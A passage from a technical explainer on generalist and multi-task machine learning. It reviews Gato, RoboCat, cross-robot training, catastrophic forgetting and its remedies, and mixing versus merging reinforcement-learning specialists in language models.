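Gato's most striking positive result came from a real robot arm, which its pretraining data showed stacking red blocks on blue ones. Reed and colleagues then gave Gato the new task of stacking a blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 0.5% of attempts (1 of 200).

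The two networks differed in more than the breadth of their training. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 successful recordings from the same kind of arm and another 387,000 from a simulation of it. Its fine-tuning data also included simulated demonstrations of the new task. The comparison therefore shows that training on stacking helps a robot learn to stack other blocks, but it doesn't show that training on text or Atari games helped.

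The appendix describes a better test, again using networks with 364 million parameters, in which simulated robot arms had to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The network pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. The network pretrained only on Control Suite data beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that Gato might not be using what it learned from text when adapting to robot tasks.

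Here too, larger networks benefited more from pretraining, even if a narrower pretraining mixture would have suited this task better. In the simulation, the full Gato recovered the expert's performance after fine-tuning on only 10 episodes, and the 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse than the larger ones.

### Did imitation limit Gato?

Wei, Sun and colleagues argued in *Is Imitation All You Need?* (2023) that an agent trained only to imitate experts memorises specific behaviour that may not carry over to new situations. Their alternative, DualMind, trains in two phases. It first learns how actions change the environment by predicting the next state and filling in missing actions. With part of its network frozen, it then learns to imitate experts according to a prompt, such as an instruction or a picture of the goal.

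Wei and colleagues trained DualMind, a 175-million-parameter network, on Meta-World and on Habitat, a simulator in which an agent navigates houses. DualMind passed 50% of the expert's score on 39 of 45 Meta-World tasks, while the same network trained by imitation alone did so on only 13. The researchers concluded that imitation may not be enough to build a truly general agent.

Gato is a partial counterexample, since it learned by imitation and scored above 50% on 44 of 45 Meta-World tasks. It was almost seven times as large as DualMind and trained on more data, which may have made up for a less efficient method. Gato reached a 90% threshold on only three tasks, compared with more than 27 for DualMind.

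Part of DualMind's advantage came from how it uses the prompt. On ten Meta-World tasks, the success rate was 29% with the prompt at the start of the sequence, as in Gato, and 76% with the prompt fed in through separate connections. Imitation alone also did worse than two-phase training when Wei and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, so the weakness of imitation is not specific to mixing domains. Imitation also cannot explain why Gato did worse than the Atari specialist, which learned by imitation too.

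### Forty-one Atari games in one network

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), working at the same time as the Gato team, kept to a single domain. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, they trained a transformer with 200 million parameters on recordings of 41 Atari games. The recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, so they included a lot of bad play.

A pure imitator would copy the bad play too. To avoid this, the network learns to predict the return before it predicts an action. When it plays, a program shifts its choice of return upward by adding a bonus to the log-probability of each possible return $R$:

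$$\log P(R) + 10\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}.$$

A return that is higher by a tenth of the full range gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The network then chooses an action that fits this higher return. The network outscored an otherwise identical imitation model on 31 of the 41 games. A smaller version did better when trained on all the recordings than when trained on only the best tenth.

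The joint agent reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the agents whose play it was trained on. Agents trained on one game each still did better. Lee and colleagues called this broadly consistent with related work on training one model for many tasks, including Gato, and expected larger models and more tasks to improve performance. But their single-game agents used different algorithms from the joint agent, so the gap may have little to do with sharing a network.

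Performance rose steadily as the transformer grew from 10 to 200 million parameters. But size did not help a joint agent trained with CQL, which applies temporal-difference learning to recorded data. After fine-tuning on new games, its larger versions did much worse, which Lee and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned their agents on five games held out of training, using 1% of the usual data for each game. Every pretrained agent beat a CQL agent trained from scratch on the same data. One of the pretrained agents also used CQL, so its better performance is evidence of positive transfer with the method held fixed, in contrast to Gato's result on boxing. But the agent trained from scratch had only 100,000 steps, far fewer than such agents usually need, and they trained each pretrained model only once because of the cost.

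Transfer between Atari games has remained uneven since then, as ScaleZero's mixed results showed.

### RoboCat keeps to robot arms

Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), another group at DeepMind, used Gato's architecture for robots alone. In *RoboCat*, they trained a network of Gato's size on 240 tasks with several types of robot arm, both simulated and real. The agent receives each task as an image of the desired result, and it learns to predict future images as well as actions.

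They also trained RoboCat-lim, a network of the same size, to study how well such an agent adapts to new tasks. It learned only to stack blocks and build simple structures, with certain objects and task variations held out. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of the blue-on-green task, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with Gato's 60%. Gato had the extra simulated demonstrations, but it had not been pretrained on the block shapes in this task. RoboCat-lim also had a different image encoder, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to leaving out Atari and text.

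On an older stacking benchmark with five sets of shapes, for which Gato had suitable training data, the average difference between the two mixtures disappeared. The table also gives results for specialists trained to imitate stacking experts.

| Shapes | RoboCat | Gato | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 87% | 58% | 75% |
| Set 2 | 70% | 59% | 61% |
| Set 3 | 82% | 81% | 74% |
| Set 4 | 93% | 96% | 95% |
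| Set 5 | 68% | 96% | 88% |
| Average | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Training on unrelated domains did not obviously hurt Gato's performance here. With at least 100 attempts per set, the large differences on sets 1 and 5 are unlikely to be due to chance, but they go in opposite directions, so breadth of training can't be their only cause.

Broader training within robotics helped the full RoboCat outperform RoboCat-lim on the tasks RoboCat-lim was trained on and adapt better to new insertion and removal tasks. Much of the added data was closely related, including many more real examples of stacking, as well as lifting and inserting objects. Bousmalis and colleagues trained the image encoder on a wider range of data than the rest of the model, adding ordinary photographs and Atari images to the robot images, and found that this variety improved generalisation.

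Bousmalis and colleagues also found a case in which the generalist's size determined whether it did better than the specialists. They fine-tuned image networks with 197 and 438 million parameters, each on a single robot task. A RoboCat with 364 million parameters did about as well as these networks on simulated stacking and at least as well on building pyramids, but worse on building towers. The full RoboCat, with 1.18 billion parameters, did better than them at building both. This resembles the invented example of tasks A and B, in which doubling the joint model's size reversed the result. Nobody trained a single-task network with 1.18 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the larger RoboCat had overcome the interference or just had more capacity than the single-task networks.

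### One network for different robot bodies

Robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras, so a movement that works on one can fail on another. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) tested whether data from some robots could still help others. For *Open X-Embodiment*, they combined 60 datasets into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They trained two existing models, RT-1 and RT-2, on data from nine robot arms and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-2 is a vision-language model that produces robot actions as if they were words.

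Both models output each action as seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. O'Neill and colleagues scaled these numbers for each dataset but did not convert them to a common coordinate system, so the same output can move two robots in very different ways. They wanted networks with enough capacity for such varied data, and reported that training on other robots' data improved several robots' performance.

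The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, RT-1-X beat the original methods in four of five domains with little data, but where data was plentiful it did not surpass RT-1 trained on a single robot. Arivazhagan and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where rare languages gained from joint training and common ones lost. The result with plentiful data is more informative because RT-1-X and RT-1 have the same design, whereas the original methods used where data was scarce differed from RT-1-X in both design and data.

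CrossFormer, a later model, covers a wider range of bodies. It is a single transformer trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 types of robot, including arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and small four-rotor aircraft. Its designers did not align the robots' observations or actions by hand. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, reports that it matches specialist policies for each robot. On that evidence, mixing very different bodies brought neither net harm nor net gain compared with the specialists.

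Several newer designs share most of the network but handle each robot's inputs or outputs separately, much as X-MOD gives each language its own modules. HPT uses a separate module for each robot to convert its observations into tokens, then passes them to a shared network. X-VLA gives each robot its own set of learned prompt vectors. UniVLA is instead designed to learn a common description of actions that applies to every robot.

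People can also supply training data without operating a robot. In a system called UMI, a person performs the task with a handheld gripper, and the system records how the gripper moves relative to its earlier position. Different robot arms can then follow the same path. This works because the person and the robot use similar grippers, which avoids much of the difference between human and robot hands.

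Another approach, Mirage, uses a policy trained on one robot to control a different robot without further training. It edits the camera image so that the original robot appears in place of the new one, and corrects for the difference in how the two robots move.

According to *Physical AI*, such designs cannot be compared directly on robots they have not trained on, because the tests differ in control methods and in how much data from the target robot each model could use. RoboCat's results with a new arm and three-fingered hand show how much such data matters. Before fine-tuning, RoboCat-lim never lifted a gear with them. The full RoboCat succeeded 56% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations with the new hand, and 86% after 1,000.

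## Catastrophic forgetting

RoboCat learned to use a new hand by fine-tuning on one more task after it had trained on all the others. A network trained in this order can lose its earlier abilities suddenly and almost completely, even if it has enough capacity for both the old and the new. Like interference in joint training, this forgetting happens because tasks share weights, but it has different remedies.

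### Why the order of training matters

In joint training, when a step harms task A, A's gradient tends to undo the harm, as in the update-and-forget loop. Once training moves on to task B alone, it no longer includes A's gradient, so nothing counteracts steps that harm A, however large the harm becomes.

A network that has just learned A is near a minimum of A's loss, where A's gradient is close to zero, so by the first-order formula a small step for B hardly changes A's loss. But the increase from curvature grows with the square of the distance moved. With the curvature of 10 from the earlier example, one move of 0.1 raises A's loss by 0.05, but ten such moves in the same direction raise it by 5.

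*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a severe case of forgetting from a 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve the number 1, such as 9 + 1, until it had learned them thoroughly, and then on 17 sums that involve the number 2. Within five trials of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and 0% after 15.

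People forget more gradually than networks. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables such as "dax" with adjectives, then slowly forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot catastrophically. French traces this to the network's use of a single set of weights for all inputs, which also lets it generalise.

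### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is *replay*, in which the developer mixes a sample of the old data into the new so that each training step again includes gradients from the old tasks. This in effect turns sequential training back into joint training, but it takes extra computation and requires access to the old data.

Companies that release a model's weights rarely release its training data. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, therefore replayed ordinary web text instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters separately on each of five tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, using 1,000 examples per task. To measure forgetting, they compared each model's average score on six general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

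Without replay, the average score fell by 15.4 points. Adding one web example for every new example doubled the training compute but reduced the drop to 5.4 points, and the models learned the new task about as well as without replay. Using three or seven web examples per new one brought little further benefit.

The replayed data should probably resemble the model's original training data. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) tried to reconstruct such data for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. When they gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it wrote an instruction of the kind it had probably been trained on. They collected 100,000 of these instructions, had three models answer them and score the answers, and kept the best answer to each.

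Ding and Wang then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 17% medical data and 83% reconstructed data. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 39.00 to 39.21. When they used each of eight public datasets instead of the reconstructed data, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81. But they did not compare these results with a run on medical data alone, so it is unclear how much forgetting the replay prevented. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the models had generated, but found it too repetitive to help much.

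### Penalising changes to important weights

A developer who has no old data can reduce forgetting by keeping the weights close to their old values. But holding every weight equally firmly would also block new learning. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore holds a weight more firmly the more the old task depends on it.

After training on task A, the program saves the weights $\theta^*$. It then estimates the importance $F_i$ of each weight by measuring how strongly the log-probability of the network's outputs changes with that weight, squaring the result and averaging it over examples of A. Finally, it trains on task B with the loss

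$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on A, with importances 10 and 0.1. Task B only requires that the weights add up to 4, so its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$. Suppose also that A's loss rises exactly as the penalty assumes, and that $\lambda$ is 1.

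| Stage | Weights | Rise in A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| After training on B without the penalty | (2, 2) | 5.05 | 0 |
| After training on B with the penalty | (1.02, 2.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Without the penalty, training changes both weights equally because B's gradient is the same for both. The penalty shifts nearly all the change to the weight that has little effect on A's loss. In this example the penalty reproduces A's missing loss exactly, so it gives the same result as joint training. In a real network it only approximates that loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values. The penalty also treats each weight separately, although the effect of changing one weight often depends on others.

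A developer can also penalise changes in the model's outputs. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the same for the new model. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and large when the new model rarely produces outputs that were common before. Swapping the two models in the formula gives a different number.

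Riemer and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning, using this swapped order. They note that, for small changes to the weights, the penalty is approximately quadratic, with a matrix of importances much like the $F_i$ above. But they computed the penalty on prompts from the new task, whereas elastic weight consolidation takes its importances from the old task.

The table shows their results, averaged over the four model sizes. The gain on the new task is the increase, in points, in an automatic score for similarity to reference answers. That score started at about 81.

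| Web examples per new example | KL penalty | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | Weak (0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | Medium (0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | None | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | Weak (0.001) | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Weak (0.001) | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The medium penalty almost eliminated forgetting but reduced the gain on the new task by more than a quarter. Combining the weak penalty with replay kept the whole gain.

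### Separate parameters

Old skills are safest when training on a new task doesn't change the parameters they use. French describes early networks that worked this way. In ALCOVE, each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to a particular point, so unfamiliar inputs activate different units from familiar ones. CALM searches for units that do not yet represent anything. X-MOD, the multilingual model with separate modules for each language, does the same on a larger scale, learning a new language with everything else frozen.

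Separating representations limits transfer here too. French reports that networks with sparse internal codes, in which few units are active at once, forgot less but generalised worse to new examples.

Training only a few parameters can still interfere with what a model learned earlier. Riemer and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's own weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on was less than 0.5% of the size of the model, yet the average loss without replay or a penalty was still 15.4 points. The add-on changes the effective values of whole weight matrices. Removing it restores the original model exactly, so a developer who knows which requests belong to the new task can use the add-on only for those.

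### Do larger models forget less?

French cites early evidence that pretraining protects against forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared in highly structured domains if the network had first trained on random samples from the domain. New examples then closely resembled what the network had already learned, so learning them changed it little.

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that modern image and language networks forgot much less when they were pretrained than when they were trained from scratch. Resistance to forgetting improved with model size and the amount of pretraining data. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width alone has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

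Some experiments on fine-tuning language models have found the opposite. In a study first released in 2023, Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more knowledge and reasoning, in the range of sizes they tested. Riemer and colleagues saw a stronger effect. Without replay or a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 9.3 points and the 14-billion one lost 20.9. The larger model started with a higher score, but it also lost a greater share of it, 31% compared with 19%, and ended slightly below the smaller model's score before fine-tuning.

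The experiments differ in their training data and methods. Riemer and colleagues used small datasets for one narrow task at a time, and they note that larger models generally forget less when they continue training on large datasets. They also chose a single step size in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all models. Larger models often need smaller steps, so this choice could explain some of the increase.

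In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 released models with the versions they were trained from. Like Zhang and colleagues, they looked at individual questions instead of the average score, and counted those whose answers changed from right to wrong.

On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later turn out wrong. If questions have $k$ options and accuracy is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after, the expected share of such changes is

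$$\frac{1 - a_0}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_1).$$

Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that would change from right to wrong through guessing alone, and subtract it from the observed share. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12% of its answers change from right to wrong. Under the formula, guessing accounts for 5.3 of those 12 points, which leaves 6.7 points of real forgetting.

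Experiments showed mostly low to moderate forgetting, and usually less in larger models. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused some forgetting across all kinds of knowledge, with little improvement outside the domain being trained. Training general models to follow instructions or reason step by step often improved mathematics, but its largest losses were in knowledge and culture. Some coding models trained on a lot of narrow reasoning data forgot much more. Averaging the weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting.

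These results make it unlikely that forgetting always gets worse with model size. But the released models also differ in data, training method and step size, so Harmon and colleagues cannot say how much model size alone contributes. A large model is probably easier to specialise without harm if the training is careful, but Riemer and colleagues' results show that a poor training procedure can still harm it.

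### Reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model produces itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and on a robot model trained to pick up a can.

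Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at a single setting would be unfair, because a smaller step size reduces both learning and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings, plotted scores on the new task against scores on older ones, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, performance on older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for mathematics.

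Of the measures they tried, the KL divergence from the original model, computed on prompts from the *new* task, best predicted the loss. This divergence can differ between two equally accurate models. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, X and Y, and the original model gives X 50% of the time, Y 10% and a wrong answer 40%.

| Model | X | Y | Wrong answer | KL divergence from the original |
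|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards both answers | 82% | 16% | 2% | 0.90 |
| Trained towards Y only | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.58 |

Suppose a model initially produces answer X five times as often as answer Y, and both earn reward. Reinforcement learning then rewards X more often, so it tends to roughly preserve the balance between them. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer is Y shifts the model towards Y.

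Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea in a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an image of an even digit. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, where the divergence and accuracy are harder to measure precisely, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

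In the small network, they could also construct the ideal supervised dataset, whose answers were all correct but as close as possible to the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning on this dataset caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers it trains on, not from the use of rewards itself. They also proved that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the original. The proof uses the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network.

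### Answers the model has just produced

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

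| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss | Reinforcement gain | Reinforcement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
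| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which could have explained the difference in forgetting. Removing the penalty changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore credit *on-policy* data, meaning answers the model being trained has just produced.

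Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' argument implies that these answers should be nearly ideal training data, since they are as close to the model's normal behaviour as correct answers can be. One possible reason for the forgetting is that a model trained repeatedly on a few fixed answers learns those particular answers instead of keeping its original range of answers. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. This takes less computation than generating new answers at every step.

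They also used a simulation to explain why a model may be able to learn something new without losing the old. It represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. A model with only one peak had to move it, and lost most of the old knowledge under both reinforcement learning and supervised training. A model that started with two peaks could move one and leave the other in place. Reinforcement learning did this, but supervised training took probability from the old peak to cover the new one. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting if the new task was far enough from both starting peaks.

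Chen and colleagues only partly confirmed the link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across two small models and three tasks. On general knowledge, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on its own answers produced a lower KL divergence than training it on the larger model's answers (39.3 compared with 48.4), but a larger loss on other tasks (34.6 points compared with 28.9). Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, so noise could explain some of the disagreement.

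Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for a better explanation of forgetting inside a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They identified which of its *attention heads*, components that pass information between positions in the text, mattered for answering chemistry questions. After supervised fine-tuning on science questions, the set of heads that mattered included 52% of the original ones. After further training with reinforcement learning, it included 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had diverged more from the original model's.

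This is a weaker challenge to Shenfeld and colleagues than it seems, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on old tasks instead of the new one. The overlap in heads is also hard to interpret. Each set contained about half of all the heads, so random sets of the same sizes would have included 46% and 51% of the original ones. These heads were also chosen for their role in chemistry questions, so they may not support the abilities the model forgot.

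Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement training in released models. They did not match the models' data or starting points, so their comparison is weak evidence about the methods themselves. Still, it suggests that supervised fine-tuning on broad, well-chosen data can be less harmful than it was in these experiments.

### Erased or only unused

A model that fails a test it used to pass may still have the ability. In an early check for this, described by French, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how quickly a network could relearn what it had lost. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later researchers found cases where the loss was more complete.

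Experimenters have applied the same test to rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and later after 8 seconds, took as long to switch back to 40 as they had taken to switch to 8. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. By this measure, the rats forgot the first interval when they learned the second, unless they had started by learning both together.

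Fine-tuning a language model may change which ability a prompt triggers. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that a fine-tuned model infers the wrong task from a prompt, and that a carefully chosen prompt can restore the apparently lost ability. Chen and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2024 suggesting that a little retraining can revive forgotten abilities.

Harmon and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they read individual answers. A coding model asked about a US president might add code to its answer, or put the answer inside the code. Other models gave a number where the test required a letter. The scoring program counted such answers as forgetting, although the model may have retained the fact.

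A model may quickly relearn a skill it seemed to have lost because it has related knowledge, so quick recovery does not prove that the skill survived. The right comparison is with a similar model that never had the skill. Restoring the ability with a prompt, without retraining, is stronger evidence that it survived.

The difference hardly matters to someone who uses the model as it is, because a wrong answer is wrong either way. It matters more for judging how narrow a specialised model is. A general model fine-tuned on one domain is not necessarily narrow, because it may keep much of its breadth, especially after reinforcement learning or training with replay, and some of what it seems to have lost may come back with a different prompt.

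### What one network can hold

Catastrophic forgetting can also happen in a network that is large enough for both tasks. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, a small network learned digits and clothing together, then got worse at clothing when it was fine-tuned on digits alone. It had enough capacity for both, and its performance fell only because training no longer included clothing.

A and B are compatible in the two-weight example too, since weights close to (1, 3) suit both. If B instead required the first weight to be 4, elastic weight consolidation with the same strength would stop that weight at 1.27, leaving B mostly unlearned. Joint training would settle on the same compromise, so changing the order of training cannot remove the conflict. The network needs another weight for B. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' narrow networks lost rare tasks even in joint training and needed more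 width to keep them.

A researcher can tell forgetting from task interference by training the same network on both tasks together, with enough data for each. If it does well on both, replay or a better fine-tuning method may prevent the forgetting. If it does worse than networks of the same size trained on each task alone, and reweighting the tasks does not help, a larger network or separate parameters are more likely to work.

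## Training specialists and combining them into one language model

A general-purpose language model has to handle mathematics, programming, science questions and other domains, and developers now teach many of these skills through reinforcement learning after pretraining. They can mix all the domains in one run, train on one domain after another, or train a specialist for each domain and combine the specialists into one model. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed the domains, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists first.

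Training on one domain after another risks making the model forget earlier ones, although reinforcement learning reduces that risk because the model learns from its own answers. *To Mix or To Merge* compares only the other two approaches, mixing domains and merging specialists. Strong interference between domains would be a good reason to train specialists, but in most experiments so far, mixing has done little harm.

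### Rewards that a program can check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's answers instead of a person. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a dataset of about 92,000 questions suited to this method. For mathematics, logic puzzles and most other domains, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For programming questions, it runs the model's code and counts it as correct only if it passes every test. Science answers can take many forms, so a small language model judges whether they agree with a reference answer. In every domain, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.

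Most of these experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that needs no critic. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $R$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The result $A$ is the answer's *advantage*. Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

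This scaling avoids the unequal reward scales that Hessel and colleagues had to correct in Atari games. Some domains can still have more influence than others because their questions differ in difficulty and answer length.

### Six domains in one run

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each of six domains, first separately and then on all 18,000 examples together. The domains were mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a piece of code does without running it) and questions about tables.

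The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained only on other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables without training examples from those domains. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given the models a lot of mathematics, code and science, which almost any reinforcement learning could bring out. Training on other domains helped with easy programming and mathematics tests, but much less with AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

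The uniform mixture did about as well as single-domain training on each domain's tests, and sometimes better. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the six domains interfered very little, though they warned that this might change with more domains. Dilution does not affect the comparison, since each domain had the same 3,000 examples in both cases. But Cheng and colleagues favoured the mixture by keeping, from every run, the version of the model with the best average over 13 tests from all domains. A specialist may have been better at its own domain at another point in training.

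The difficulty of the training examples can matter as much as their domain. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on easy programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it has learned a new ability or because it uses an existing one more reliably. To distinguish between these, Cheng and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had probably only made existing solutions more likely. On logic puzzles that are rare in pretraining data, the trained models solved problems that the untrained ones could not, which is better evidence of a new ability. Both results depend somewhat on how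 randomly the models choose their tokens.

### A mixture that hurt puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues reported a clearer loss in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The table gives average accuracy on two or three tests per domain.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
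| None | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1% | 74.9% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% |
| All three | 49.8% | 73.6% (calculated from the overall average) | 49.7% |

The three-way mixture had the best average over the seven tests, 56.57%. It matched or nearly matched the best single-domain result in mathematics and code, but scored 12 points lower on puzzles than the model trained on puzzles alone. Li and colleagues suggest that puzzles need a high degree of specialisation.

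Part of the loss may simply come from less practice on the puzzles, which is a form of dilution. The model went through them 25 times when it trained on nothing else, but only 12 times in any mixture that included mathematics. A run with equal practice would show how much of the 12-point loss comes from interference.

Training on mathematics and puzzles left code accuracy 22.56 points below the untrained model's, the most striking result in the table. The training mixture contained no code, so the drop is a case of forgetting, and adding code examples prevented it. The model may also have kept some of its coding ability, with the format of its answers hiding it. When Li and colleagues tested one trained model with a different prompt template from the one used in training, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 73.2% to 1.8%.

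Answer format probably exaggerates some of the gains too. On one of the two puzzle tests, the untrained model scored only 0.27%, and training on code alone raised this to 31%. That training more likely taught the model to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read than to solve these puzzles.

### Mixing compared with separate training

*To Mix or To Merge* compares the two approaches most directly. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on about 14 million examples, then trained five specialists from it by reinforcement learning for 400 steps each. A mixed run from the same starting point lasted 1,000 steps. The last two columns of the table show single models that combine the five specialists by distillation or by merging their weights. Each score is an average over the tests for that domain.

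| Domain | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Mixed training | Distilled | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Coding | 54.0 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Following instructions | 59.0 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| Using software tools | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 |

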